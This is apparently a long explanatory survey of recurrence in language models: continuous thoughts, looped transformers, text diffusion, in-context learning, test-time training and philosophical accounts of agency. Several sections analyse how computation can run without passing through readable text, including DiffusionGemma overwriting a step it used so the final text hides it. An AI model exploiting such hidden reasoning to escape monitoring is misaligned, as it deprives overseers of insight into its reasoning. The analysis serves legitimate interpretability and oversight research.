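In ProsQA, the model has to find a path through a web of statements about how concepts are related. The model that wrote out its steps often took a wrong path and then invented a link to get out of it. Hao and colleagues think that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, unlike a written token, which commits the model to one, so the model can explore them together and eliminate the bad ones later.

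### More time and more memory

Suppose each cell in a table points to another cell:

```
cell          1   2   3   4   5   6
points to     4   6   5   3   2   1
```

The task is to follow three pointers from cell 1, follow three more from cell 2, and report both final cells. Here is how it goes for a loop that can keep one cell number between rounds, a loop that can keep two, and a model that writes one number per step:

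```
round             1      2      3      4      5      6
keeps one         4      3      5      6      1      4
keeps two        4,6    3,1    5,4
writes text       4      3      5      6      1      4
```

The right answer is 5 and 4. The one-number loop finds the 5 in round 3 but has to overwrite it to start on the other path. Running it longer would let it find the 5 again, but it would lose the 4. The written model takes the same six steps and can still read the 5 at the end.

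Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, turns this into a theorem about loops with a small state. A Turing machine can imitate such a loop by storing its current state, rereading the question as often as necessary, and replacing the old state with the new one. It reuses the same memory every round, so the memory it needs is proportional to:

```
size of the state in bits + log(length of question) + log(number of rounds)
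```

More rounds require more memory only because the machine has to count them, and counting to a million takes just 20 bits. So if the state grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the question's length, the loop still needs little memory after polynomially many rounds.

This rules out P-complete problems, assuming that some problems in P need more than a small memory, which theorists generally accept but haven't proved. Every problem in P can be translated into a P-complete problem, such as computing a circuit's output, using very little memory. If a small-state loop could solve one P-complete problem, every problem in P would therefore need only a small memory. A polynomially long chain of text can solve every problem in P, as described earlier.

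The theorem doesn't apply to Huginn, which keeps a vector of 5,280 numbers for every position in the text. At 16 bits per number, a question of 100 tokens gives it a state of about 8.4 million bits. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each written token can hold at most 16 bits, and the model would have to write 528,000 tokens to match the capacity of that state. Loops that keep a vector at every position can also solve P-complete problems if they have enough spare positions for scratch space. Those positions have to be provided in advance, whereas a model that writes tokens adds positions as it goes.

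Zhang also trained small loops to follow one to eight paths at once through a table of 16 cells. Loops with fewer memory slots than paths averaged 4.1% accuracy. A loop with a vector for every cell scored 99.9% on two, four or eight paths. Four of the ten training runs with one slot and one path went badly, so having enough slots didn't guarantee success.

This experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. Each slot was a vector that could hold far more than one cell number, so the loops with too few slots may have failed because they didn't learn to pack several numbers into one vector. Every loop also ran for 16 rounds, so the results don't show whether more rounds would have helped.

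### Exchanging tokens for rounds

A looped model with enough memory can replace written steps with hidden ones. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, running its block L times per token and writing only one token for every L steps of the simulation.

The construction stores the machine's data in queues. At each step, the network takes a symbol from the front of every queue and adds one to the back. In Zhou and Lu's example, a queue holds seven symbols, so the symbol that comes off at step 9 went on at step 3. With three rounds per token, the simulation runs like this:

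```
steps done in one pass     symbols come from steps     state written
      6,  7,  8                  0, 1, 2                at step  9
      9, 10, 11                  3, 4, 5                at step 12
     12, 13, 14                  6, 7, 8                at step 15
```

The states at steps 10 and 11 never appear in the text. The queue's length matters because each round can read only what the same round stored at earlier tokens. A symbol stays in the queue for six steps, which is exactly two tokens' worth of rounds, so the second round at one token reads the symbol that the second round stored two tokens earlier.

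A model could run another 3,000 steps by generating 3,000 tokens with one round each, or 1,000 tokens with three rounds each. Both options use the same total number of rounds. They also store the same amount of data, because each position in the second option stores three sets of results. But the second option does more of the computation inside the network, so we can no longer infer the number of serial steps from the length of the text.

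The proof assumes that the cache already contains the right values when generation starts, and it doesn't show that training could produce a network like this. Zhou and Lu suspect training one would be hard, because ordinary training scores the written tokens and gives no direct signal about the hidden steps between them. Kim and Suzuki's work on parity, described earlier, gives some reason to take this seriously, since their small networks learned the task only when training guided the intermediate steps.

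### Hidden depth that grows with the text

In Zhou and Lu's design, a result from the last round can return to the first only through a written token. Some looped models remove this restriction as a side effect of saving memory. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains, a standard cache stores separate keys and values for every layer in every round, so 32 rounds take up 32 times as much memory as one. Geiping and colleagues describe a cheaper scheme with a fixed number of slots, in which later rounds overwrite the results of earlier ones. With ten rounds and five slots, the rounds share them like this:

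```
slot                    1       2       3       4       5
rounds that use it     1, 6    2, 7    3, 8    4, 9    5, 10
```

When the model finishes a token, slot 1 contains the results of round 6. Round 1 of the next token reads that slot, so it starts with information from six rounds into the previous token's computation. Five rounds later, the model overwrites slot 1 again, and the following token reads the new results. Each token can therefore add about five rounds to a single hidden chain. After 1,000 tokens, that chain could be some 5,000 rounds long, even though no token gets more than ten rounds.

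In this design, even a row of dots could add depth, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because the tokens would only have to give the model more steps. This design is the exception mentioned earlier to the argument that long serial reasoning has to pass through readable text.

A trained model won't necessarily use this path. It exists only when the software processes tokens one at a time, as it does during generation. Training normally runs all the positions of a text together, so no results from round 6 exist yet when round 1 runs. A model would probably need some training on its own step-by-step generation to learn to use the path.

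### Altering the hidden steps

Researchers can't edit a hidden step as they would edit a number in a text, but they can replace its vector. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained four models to use either written steps or five continuous thoughts, then gave them the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU. They swapped each question's steps with those from another question and measured accuracy before and after:

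```
                    written steps             continuous thoughts
                  own      swapped              own      swapped
Llama 3 8B       62.8%      43.4%              60.9%      61.0%
Llama 2 7B       75.2%      25.3%              39.7%      40.6%
Qwen 2.5 7B      75.2%      37.3%              71.3%      69.9%
Falcon 3 7B      70.5%      23.7%              74.4%      71.0%
```

Swapping written steps changed 53% to 75% of the answers, while swapping continuous thoughts changed only 8% to 23%. The paper concludes that the continuous thoughts are placeholders and that the rest of the network does the reasoning.

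That seems right for these models on these questions, but it's too broad a conclusion about the method. The models were trained to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles and then tested on questions that rely heavily on knowledge, where they may not have needed intermediate steps. ProsQA, where continuous thoughts improved accuracy by about 20 points, would have been a better test. The comparison may also exaggerate how much the models depended on written steps, because a chain from another question can contain that question's answer, and a model might copy it.

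In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found more dependence on hidden steps when they tested models on the kinds of problems the models had trained on. They studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, which trains a model's hidden steps to resemble the internal vectors of a model that writes its steps out. Each model took six hidden steps, and the researchers set one of them to zero. On GSM8K, this changed around 10% to 20% of the answers for several models, and sometimes more. On a common-sense test, it mostly changed less than 10%.

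So the hidden steps affect the answers to arithmetic problems, though usually not decisively. The evidence for serial dependence is weaker than in the best experiments on text. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed a written name, the model usually gave the particular answer that followed from the change. With the hidden steps, any changed answer counts, and a vector of zeros may disrupt a model just because it is an unusual input.

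Li, Bai and colleagues also measured how much changing one step affected each later step. In models that wrote their steps, the influence ran mainly from each step to the next. In the latent models, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early step to the last. A loop like the parity program would look more like the written chains, since each state depends on the one before. The latent models seem to have learned to do different jobs at different steps.

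The claim that continuous thoughts keep several options open got partial support. The researchers took yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways on different attempts, and estimated its preference after each hidden step. Judging by the probabilities it gave each answer, the model favored one answer from early on. A different way of reading the vectors still found support for the other answer until the last step. The vectors can therefore retain information about an alternative, but this doesn't show that the model was using it to search.

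These experiments don't cover looped transformers such as Huginn. Zhang cites a 2025 study of Huginn by Lu and colleagues, which found only marginal gains from extra rounds and little evidence of a readable hidden chain of thought.

### A draft the model can overwrite

Text diffusion models repeat their computation on a whole draft at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies one that Google adapted from its Gemma 4 model. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises every position in up to 48 rounds, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. Later words can affect earlier ones, which is impossible in ordinary generation. For longer outputs, the model finishes one block, adds it to the context and starts another.

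Between rounds, the model passes on the current draft and one vector for each position. The vector is an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. Whether people can read these intermediate states makes a big difference to the model's opaque serial depth, the longest computation it can do without passing through something interpretable:

```

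depth     compared with Gemma 4
Gemma 4 26B                                    21,235              1.0
DiffusionGemma, states readable                23,571              1.1
DiffusionGemma, states unreadable             608,016             28.6
```

The last figure assumes all 48 rounds, so in normal use the depth would be about a third of that.

To test whether the states are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens in each vector with a probability above 3%. The model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. More than 85% of the tokens they kept matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. The rounds therefore seem to pass on mostly guesses about the final text, which supports the lower figure. The other tokens could still carry something else.

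The draft gives the model a chance to revise earlier text in light of what it writes later, which append-only text doesn't allow. When asked to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then explain, DiffusionGemma first put 9 as the answer. Over the next three rounds, it filled in the reasoning below and changed the 9 to 8, which is correct because 400 itself doesn't count. But DiffusionGemma doesn't always revise its mistakes, and sometimes it commits to an answer before it has worked out the reasoning.

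Overwriting can also hide a step that the model needed. In another example, the model had to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often succeeded by writing the 3, using it to calculate the next numbers, and then replacing it with "Gold", so the finished text didn't show the 3.

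## How does feedback through the context differ from feedback through the weights?

Feedback through the context gives a model exact results that it can use immediately, but only for as long as the software keeps the text. Feedback through the weights lasts across conversations and can hold far more information, but it usually takes many examples and may not preserve any particular result. For some small problems, the two give identical answers. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn without changing its weights.

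### What each one stores

Suppose a model finds a substitution that makes a difficult integral easy. Once the model writes the substitution down, every later step can use it, but when the conversation ends and the software discards the text, the model is exactly as it was before. If the developers instead train the model on its solution, the weights change slightly. The model may then do better on similar integrals in other conversations, though it might not be able to state the substitution it found.

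We can compare the capacities using Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model from the section on what passes between tokens. If its weights take 16 bits each, then:

```
full context:    32,768 tokens × 18 bits           =        589,824 bits
weights:         about 1 billion weights × 16 bits = 16,000,000,000 bits
```

The weights have about 27,000 times the capacity of the text. Capacity doesn't measure how much the model has learned, though, and most of the weights' capacity is already used for things like grammar and general knowledge. One training example changes the weights very little, whereas one sentence in the context can completely change the next answer.

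### Keeping a secret word

Feedback through the context lasts only as long as the software keeps the text. Many chat systems discard a model's reasoning after each reply and keep only the visible conversation. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this prevents a model from hosting the game, in which the host has to choose a secret word and say whether it contains each letter the player guesses.

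Suppose the visible pattern is "_ A _ E" and the player guesses K. The correct answer is yes if the secret word is CAKE and no if it is GAME. A model that can read only the conversation has the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in either and can't be reliably right about both words. Choosing a word in its reasoning doesn't help if the software has since deleted that reasoning.

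The proof has a loophole, because a model could play consistently without notes if it always chose CAKE or used a fixed rule to derive its word from the player's opening message. But without notes, the model can't keep a secret that varies independently of the visible text.

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of the conversation. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, where every candidate fit the clues so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed:

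```
                              GPT-OSS    GPT-OSS    Qwen3    Qwen3
                                20B       120B       32B      235B
visible conversation only         2         12         4       12
keeps all its reasoning          94         82        94       98
keeps short private notes        76         98        92      100
```

Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from the conversation, did no better than the first row, scoring 0% to 14%. The private notes usually took under 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. But notes weren't always enough. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, the same kind of notes raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 96% but Qwen3 32B only from 12% to 18%.

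These results seem to conflict with Mouseli and Moayedi's finding that deleting a model's earlier reasoning hardly affected how well it kept track of locked files. But their model could still see the list of events and work out the locks again, whereas the word in Hangman exists only in the deleted text.

### A gradient step inside an attention layer

In-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, makes the two kinds of feedback harder to distinguish. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a layer of attention can give the same result as a step of gradient descent, the method that normally changes the weights.

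Take a very small model that predicts an output by multiplying the input by one weight, w. It has two examples, in which an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and we want its prediction for an input of 3. Gradient descent multiplies each error by its input, adds up the results, and moves w in the opposite direction. With a starting weight of 0 and a step factor of 0.2:

```
example     error at w = 0     error × input
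(1, 2)        0 - 2 = -2            -2
(2, 4)        0 - 4 = -4            -8
                              sum  -10

new weight  =  0 - 0.2 × (-10)  =  2
prediction  =  2 × 3            =  6
```

Now suppose an attention layer reads the same examples. It uses each example's input as the key, its output as the value and the new input, 3, as the query. The score for each example is its key times the query:

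```
example     key × query     score × value
(1, 2)       1 × 3 = 3          3 × 2 =  6
(2, 4)       2 × 3 = 6          6 × 4 = 24
                                  sum   30

prediction  =  0.2 × 30  =  6
```

The answers match because both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the examples into a weight and then applies it to the new input. Attention compares the new input with each example and then adds up the results, so it never computes the weight. (In von Oswald and colleagues' version, the layer produces −6 and a later operation reverses the sign.)

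Several layers can carry out several steps. Each layer subtracts what it has already explained from the examples' outputs and passes on the remainder. With a smaller factor of 0.1, the process goes like this:

```
                  outputs left to explain     prediction for 3
start                     2, 4                     0
after layer 1             1, 2                     3
after layer 2             0.5, 1                   4.5
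after layer 3             0.25, 0.5                5.25
```

The number of layers therefore limits the number of steps in one forward pass, unless the network finds a faster method.

The proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. In ordinary attention, softmax would turn the scores of 3 and 6 into weights that add up to 1, so the result would be a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9. A real transformer would have to correct for this elsewhere.

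Linear attention could also add up 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 once, throw away the examples, and multiply every new query by that total. The 10 would then act as a weight, although it would be part of the network's temporary state. Researchers have called such values "fast weights" since the 1990s. Fast weights disappear when the software clears the state, and the rule for updating them depends on the ordinary weights, which don't change.

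### Do language models learn this way?

Small transformers trained on this kind of problem do something very close to gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear-attention layers on random problems with ten examples each. The layers' predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, even on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones in the proof. When the researchers ran a trained layer repeatedly, shrinking each update by a quarter, its error fell just as it did with repeated gradient steps.

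*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain why training finds this solution. It proves that for random linear problems, a single linear-attention layer with the lowest possible error carries out one gradient step. With more layers, von Oswald and colleagues' models outperformed plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was worse with softmax attention.

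It's much less certain that large language models do this. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their models specifically to fit lines and curves, and they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Language models also process text from left to right, so the vectors for an early example can't depend on later ones. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this restriction turns the method into a version of gradient descent that processes examples in sequence with steps that don't shrink, so it may never settle on the best answer. The survey describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

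*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a rival explanation, in which a model averages the predictions of several hypotheses that fit the examples. In our problem, the rule might be to double the input, which gives 6, or to raise 2 to the power of the input, which gives 8. A model that gave the first rule a 90% probability and the second 10% would predict 6.2. A gradient step on a single weight can't represent the second rule. But on simple linear problems the two explanations can give very similar predictions, so a good match with gradient descent doesn't rule out averaging.

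### Improving with practice

These models receive correct examples from someone else. A fixed-weight model that learned from the results of its own actions would be more impressive, and DeepMind researchers Laskin, Wang and colleagues claimed to have built one in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022).

In Dark Room, one of the tasks Laskin and colleagues used, a player searches a 9 × 9 grid for an invisible goal. The player is given its position, has 20 moves per attempt, and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train separate players for many goals and recorded their histories, from early failures to later successes. They then trained a transformer to predict the next move from a stretch of history that covered several attempts. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and let it play with a new goal,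 adding its moves and rewards to the context.

The frozen transformer improved from one attempt to the next. It needed less experience than the players it had learned from, though those players eventually did slightly better. It worked well only when its context covered two to four attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play generally failed to improve. A harder task required finding an invisible key and then an invisible door. The transformer did nearly as well as possible on this task, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions.

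*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the results could be explained by a much simpler rule, which is to go back to where an earlier attempt ended if it earned a reward, and otherwise to wander around. The transformer trained on expert play couldn't have learned this rule, because experts always reach the goal, so their histories never show how to respond to failure. The post suggests testing whether a transformer trained on Dark Room could learn a very different task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

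This criticism is persuasive because the model needed to learn very little. Choosing one of 81 goals takes about 6.3 bits, and choosing a key and a door takes about 12.7. The model did use its own experience to improve, so this is a form of context feedback, but the experiments don't show that it could learn a complicated skill this way. The post's author adds in the comments that old experience drops out of a limited context, which matters more in large or unpredictable environments, where a single successful attempt doesn't reveal how to win.

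### Can a frozen network keep learning?

Skeptics also argue more broadly from examples of what they consider real continual learning, such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and the deep Q-network, which learned Atari games by trial and error. These systems have one rule for choosing actions and another for permanently changing the weights. They can start from random weights, build each new skill on earlier ones until they reach expert level, and discover strategies that nobody has shown them.

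Feedback through the weights resembles the way people learn over a career. An excellent set of notes can't replace twenty years of work in a field for a teenager, partly because the teenager lacks the concepts needed to use them. Skeptics say that a longer context likewise gives a model more information but not new ways of thinking. They doubt that a model with fixed weights could understand, criticize and extend an entirely unfamiliar science after reading a textbook on it. If they're right, a group of such models isolated for a century wouldn't produce whole new fields of knowledge, though a group of people might.

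One reply is that language models learn by imitating text, so perhaps they could also imitate the process of learning. Skeptics answer by imagining a transformer trained to predict a deep Q-network's moves as that network improves over a million updates. We then freeze the transformer's weights and have it play. To keep improving as the Q-network did, the transformer would have to use its temporary internal vectors to reproduce the effects of a million changes to the Q-network's weights.

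An ideal learner that could search every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's own learning algorithm. Training a transformer searches only that transformer's possible weights, and it ends up with whichever ones predict the moves best. Skeptics think the result will be a poor copy of the learning process, even with 10,000 forward passes of chain of thought. They accept that a model can imitate a few gradient steps, or a person both before and after a month of study. But they don't expect it to imitate the change itself in a way that would extend to years of work on a subject missing from its training data. They think the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does over millions of updates is to run those updates.

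The limit of 10,000 forward passes makes their case fairly strong. With Gemma's vocabulary, 10,000 tokens can hold at most 180,000 bits. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, so the text couldn't hold even one copy of it. The cache holds much more, but layer 1 can't read what later layers store there.

With no limit on the number of tokens, the argument is wrong about what is possible. Transformers that write intermediate tokens are Turing complete, as described earlier, so some transformer could carry out the Q-network's learning algorithm in text. But if every update changed all million weights and each new value took one token, a million updates would take a trillion tokens, or about 32 years at 1,000 tokens per second. The theorem also doesn't show that training would produce such a transformer.

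But a model might not need to copy gradient descent to keep learning. It might use a method that takes less computation, such as writing down general principles and revising them. We can't infer how well this would work from the computation needed to simulate a Q-network.

### Notes and new training

Notes are the most obvious way to extend learning beyond one context. A model could lose a new board game, write down why, and have a fresh copy read the notes before the next game. If this kept working, the system would improve indefinitely without any change to its weights. It would also need far fewer games than ordinary training does, because models can often learn from a handful of examples in their context.

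The skeptics respond that the notes are only as useful as the model's ability to apply them. The rules of chess fit on a page, but reading them doesn't make anyone a grandmaster, and much of a grandmaster's skill may be impossible to write down. Some new concepts do fit in text, though. A good definition takes a few lines and can shorten every proof that follows.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as learning. Some people would say a system is clearly learning if it can fill a database with the useful contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks, whether or not its weights change. The factual question is whether a model with fixed weights can use such a database as fluently as a trained expert would. We could test this by giving one copy of a model notes on an unfamiliar subject, training another copy on the same notes, and seeing whether the gap in their performance widens as the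 notes grow.

Another reply is that developers can train a model on what it has worked out in context, so that it no longer needs that context. This might well allow continual learning, but it doesn't refute the skeptics, because the lasting change would come from updates to the weights. It does make their argument less important in practice, since developers don't have to rely on context alone.

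### Moving results into the weights

Reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning combines feedback through the context with feedback through the weights. While R1-Zero wrote a solution, for example, it could get feedback only through the text it had already written, but training then adjusted its weights to make successful solutions more likely. This kind of training is better at teaching habits, such as trying a second method, than at storing the result of a particular calculation. It normally ends before the model is released, so the model doesn't learn from users' problems in this way.

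Context distillation tries to store specific material in a model's weights. One copy of the model can read a document, and training adjusts a second copy until it gives the same answers without the document. This can take minutes per document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to do this in one pass. The network reads the document and produces a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the model's weights. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, an adapter of the smallest size used in the paper's main tests would need 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

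They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B. On SQuAD, a reading test with short passages, the adapted model got 82.5% of the score it got when it could read the passage. The table shows the results for a test with longer documents, again compared with reading the text:

```

relative score    time per document
distillation using the test question              90%                40 s
Doc-to-LoRA                                       86%               0.2 s
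distillation using 25 generated questions         75%               465 s
distillation using 5 generated questions          70%                73 s
```

The first method isn't usable in practice, because it requires knowing the question in advance. Doc-to-LoRA came close to its score in a fraction of a second, but putting the document in the context still gave the best score.

The adapter's main advantage is that it uses little memory. In another test, the model had to recall a four-digit number from a long text. With the adapter, its accuracy was nearly perfect for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times its context limit. For a 128,000-token text, the adapter added less than 50 megabytes of memory, compared with over 12 gigabytes for reading the text in context. By that length, the adapter's accuracy had begun to decline, and the model reading in context had already failed.

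Doc-to-LoRA is only weak evidence against the skeptics' view. The network that writes the adapters has fixed weights, and it processes each section of a long document separately before joining the results, so it doesn't use what it stored from one section to understand the next. The tests also measure whether a model can answer questions about a text, not whether it can build on what it learned.

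Test-time training is more direct, since it updates the weights by gradient descent while the model reads. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares it with ordinary reading of the same text. Test-time training reduced the error of models with softmax attention in predicting a document by 5% to 20%, and these models did better with it than with the full text in context. Models that partly use linear attention improved by less than 1%. The paper attributes this to their internal state already doing this kind of learning, which fits the equivalence between linear attention and gradient steps, but it tried only one training recipe, and another might have helped these models more.

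The updated weights improved prediction, but they retrieved nothing on eight tests of long texts and knowledge. When the same method was used to store facts, the model picked up their format and its reasoning got worse. But when distillation turned a conclusion that a model had reached into a behavior, the model did as well as it had with the conclusion in its context, and its reasoning stayed intact.

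Doc-to-LoRA's adapters did store facts, so the failure doesn't apply to all quick weight updates. The training objective may explain the difference. Training a model to predict a document rewards it for matching the document's style and format, which account for many of the words. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains on questions that the model can answer only if it has stored the content.

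## Does feeding a model's output back to it make it an agent?

A loop alone doesn't make a system an agent, but it can supply some of what philosophers think agency requires. How much depends on what comes back to the model and on which account of agency we use.

In an early online argument, one person said that a language model has less agency than a slug because it can't choose its input and has to take in whatever training data it gets. Someone else replied that this would be trivial to change, since the model both reads and writes text, so its output could become its input, or it could write console commands and read what the computer returned. They were talking past each other, because the objection was about the data a model learns from and the reply was about the text it reads after training.

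### Three loops

Suppose we ask a model to fix a program that adds up a list of prices but gets the wrong total. The model writes that the program probably skips the last price, and its later forward passes take that sentence as input. We can call this the reasoning loop. The loop feeds back only text the model wrote, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the model gets no new information that would show the mistake.

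If the model can also run the program, software carries out the model's command and adds the result to the context. In this tool loop, the model might read that the total is still wrong, a result it didn't write and may not have predicted.

In the training loop, developers score many attempts at problems like this one and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The adjusted weights remain after the software discards the text.

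```
loop         what comes back                       what changes
reasoning    the model's own text                  the context
tool         results from outside the model        the context and the world
training     adjustments based on scored attempts  the weights
```

A system can have any of these loops without the others. A chatbot that reasons before answering has only the first while it runs, and a model can use tools repeatedly without its weights changing.

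### Who controls the tool loop?

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical tool loop. The software builds a prompt from the user's goal, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier results. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping condition. The software therefore determines which tools exist, when to stop, how to recover from errors and what to remember. If the system keeps trying after a failure, it may be because a programmer wrote a retry rule.

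The paper contrasts this with the brain, which has many layers of control. Fast loops in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal upright without any information about where it is going or why. Other circuits choose between competing actions, and the cortex adds predictions that influence the older circuits without replacing them. Each layer has its own state and can learn in its own way. Brains evolved to predict because prediction improves control. Developers of language models worked in the opposite order, first training a network to predict text and then adding software that turns the text into actions.

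The "Cartesian cut" is the boundary between the network and that software. The name refers to Descartes' division between mind and body, although the paper makes no claim about minds. Information about the state of the task has to cross the boundary to the model as text, and small changes in the format of that text can change what the system does. The paper also claims that all of the system's recurrent processing has to pass through tokens, which is slightly too strong because the key-value cache also carries information from one step to the next.

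Training a model by reinforcement learning on its own actions wouldn't remove the cut if outside software still handled the tools, the memory and the stopping rule. Developers would have to move those functions into the learned network to remove it. According to the paper, such systems would probably cope better with changing environments but be harder to constrain and audit.

Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, thinks we should look for agency in the larger system rather than in the language model alone. The model has learned from the writing of millions of people, so it doesn't have one person's perspective. On its own, it also has no lasting desires or memories that carry over between conversations, and it can't keep a long plan stable. If you insult a chatbot, it may reply angrily, but the anger disappears if you delete the insult from the context.

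Buckner suggests that a language model could instead do the job of inner speech. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky noticed that young children talk to themselves and argued that this helps them solve problems. A child learning to tie shoelaces might recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the order of the steps. Over time, this talk becomes silent, but adults still use it to plan and direct their attention.

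A Google robot called Inner Monologue works somewhat like this. One module described the scene in words, another reported whether each action had succeeded, and the language model received these reports alongside its own plans. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at why the attempt had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter block. The report of failure had to come from outside the model, because the reasoning loop couldn't have provided it.

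Inner speech can't be necessary for agency, since some people report having almost none and still reason well. Buckner accepts this and treats inner speech as one of several strategies, which also include mental images and counting on fingers.

### Agency as staying alive

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that no software added to a language model has yet made it an agent. They use an account of agency with three conditions, illustrated by a bacterium swimming toward sugar.

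The first condition, individuality, is that the system produces or sustains itself. The bacterium makes its own membrane and the chemicals inside it, and so separates itself from its surroundings. The second, normativity, is that the system's own existence determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad because of how they affect the processes that keep it going. The third, interactional asymmetry, is that the system is the source of what it does. The bacterium controls its own movement up the sugar gradient. A hospital patient also has needs, but when a nurse meets them, the nurse is the source of the action.

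On this account, language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. People build a model and keep it running, and using it doesn't change the network. Its training objective comes from its developers, and a wrong answer doesn't put its existence at risk. It mostly reacts to prompts. But Barandiaran and Almendros think that feeding its output back gives it a powerful form of recursion, because the output changes what the model responds to next. Memory systems, planning and tools strengthen this effect. So the loop contributes something to agency on this account, but it can't make up for the two missing conditions.

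One account compares a language model to Leonard, the main character in *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. His case seems to show that external notes can be part of how an agent works. But Leonard had a body to look after and things he wanted before he wrote any notes, and the account holds that a language model has nothing comparable.

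Two of Barandiaran and Almendros's claims are weaker than the rest. The first is that models never realize they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. The experiments with planted errors showed that reasoning models sometimes correct errors without being asked, although not reliably. The second is that a model's own activity doesn't affect it. This is true of a deployed model, but during training, reinforcement learning changes the weights according to what the model wrote.

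This matters because individuality doesn't have to be biological on this account. A person is also a network of habits that persists through use, and we shape those habits by acting. A model that trains on its own attempts acquires something like habits in the same way. The paper's best reply is that the developers still choose what to reward, so the model's norms aren't its own. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the objection about individuality more than the one about normativity.

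None of the three loops would satisfy this account, which requires a system whose continued existence depends on its actions. A program that had to earn money to pay for the computers it ran on, and stopped running when the money ran out, would have something at stake, unlike a chatbot. But it still wouldn't produce its own parts the way a bacterium does.

### Agency as having a history

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define agents as systems that things can be "up to", and they deliberately leave life and consciousness out of their account. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. An automatic door also interacts with its surroundings, but nothing about how it does so is up to it.

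What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the range of ways it can interact with the world), and its environment. The agent's actions change all three, and these changes influence what it does next. Agents also develop new goals while pursuing their original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds.

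Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this to two systems from 2023. One of them, Coscientist, was a language model that could search the web and operate laboratory equipment. When a user asked for a particular chemical reaction, it looked up suitable conditions and later carried out the reaction in a real laboratory. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider it more of a tool than an agent because, although it acted with little human help, its goal was a task someone had set and its instructions specified how to use each module.

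The other system was a simulated town called Smallville, where ChatGPT controlled the characters. Each character started with a paragraph about its job and relationships. Software then recorded what the character did and experienced, and the model used these records to plan the character's next actions. Buckner reports that the 25 characters came up with the idea of a Valentine's Day party, planned it and held it.

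Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that these characters fit their model within the simulation, so they are arguably genuine agents there. The town's creators didn't go that far and compared the characters to animated Disney figures. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up events, which raises doubts about whether the design would work in the real world.

This account requires the tool loop, real or simulated, and lasting memory. It doesn't seem to require the training loop, because each character's history was text stored outside the model.

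### Accounts that ask for less

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning from unexpected results and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the dust level has a little agency. A language model that can look up film times, read reviews and buy a ticket has more. On this account, each loop can increase a system's agency by strengthening some of these capacities, without having to turn a non-agent into an agent. The tool loop strengthens several, since it lets the model act and compare the result with its prediction.

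In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the philosopher Patrick Butlin's account of agency. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose its outputs for their "instrumental value", meaning how well they serve a goal that takes several steps to reach. Millière and Buckner conclude that many language-model agents arguably qualify.

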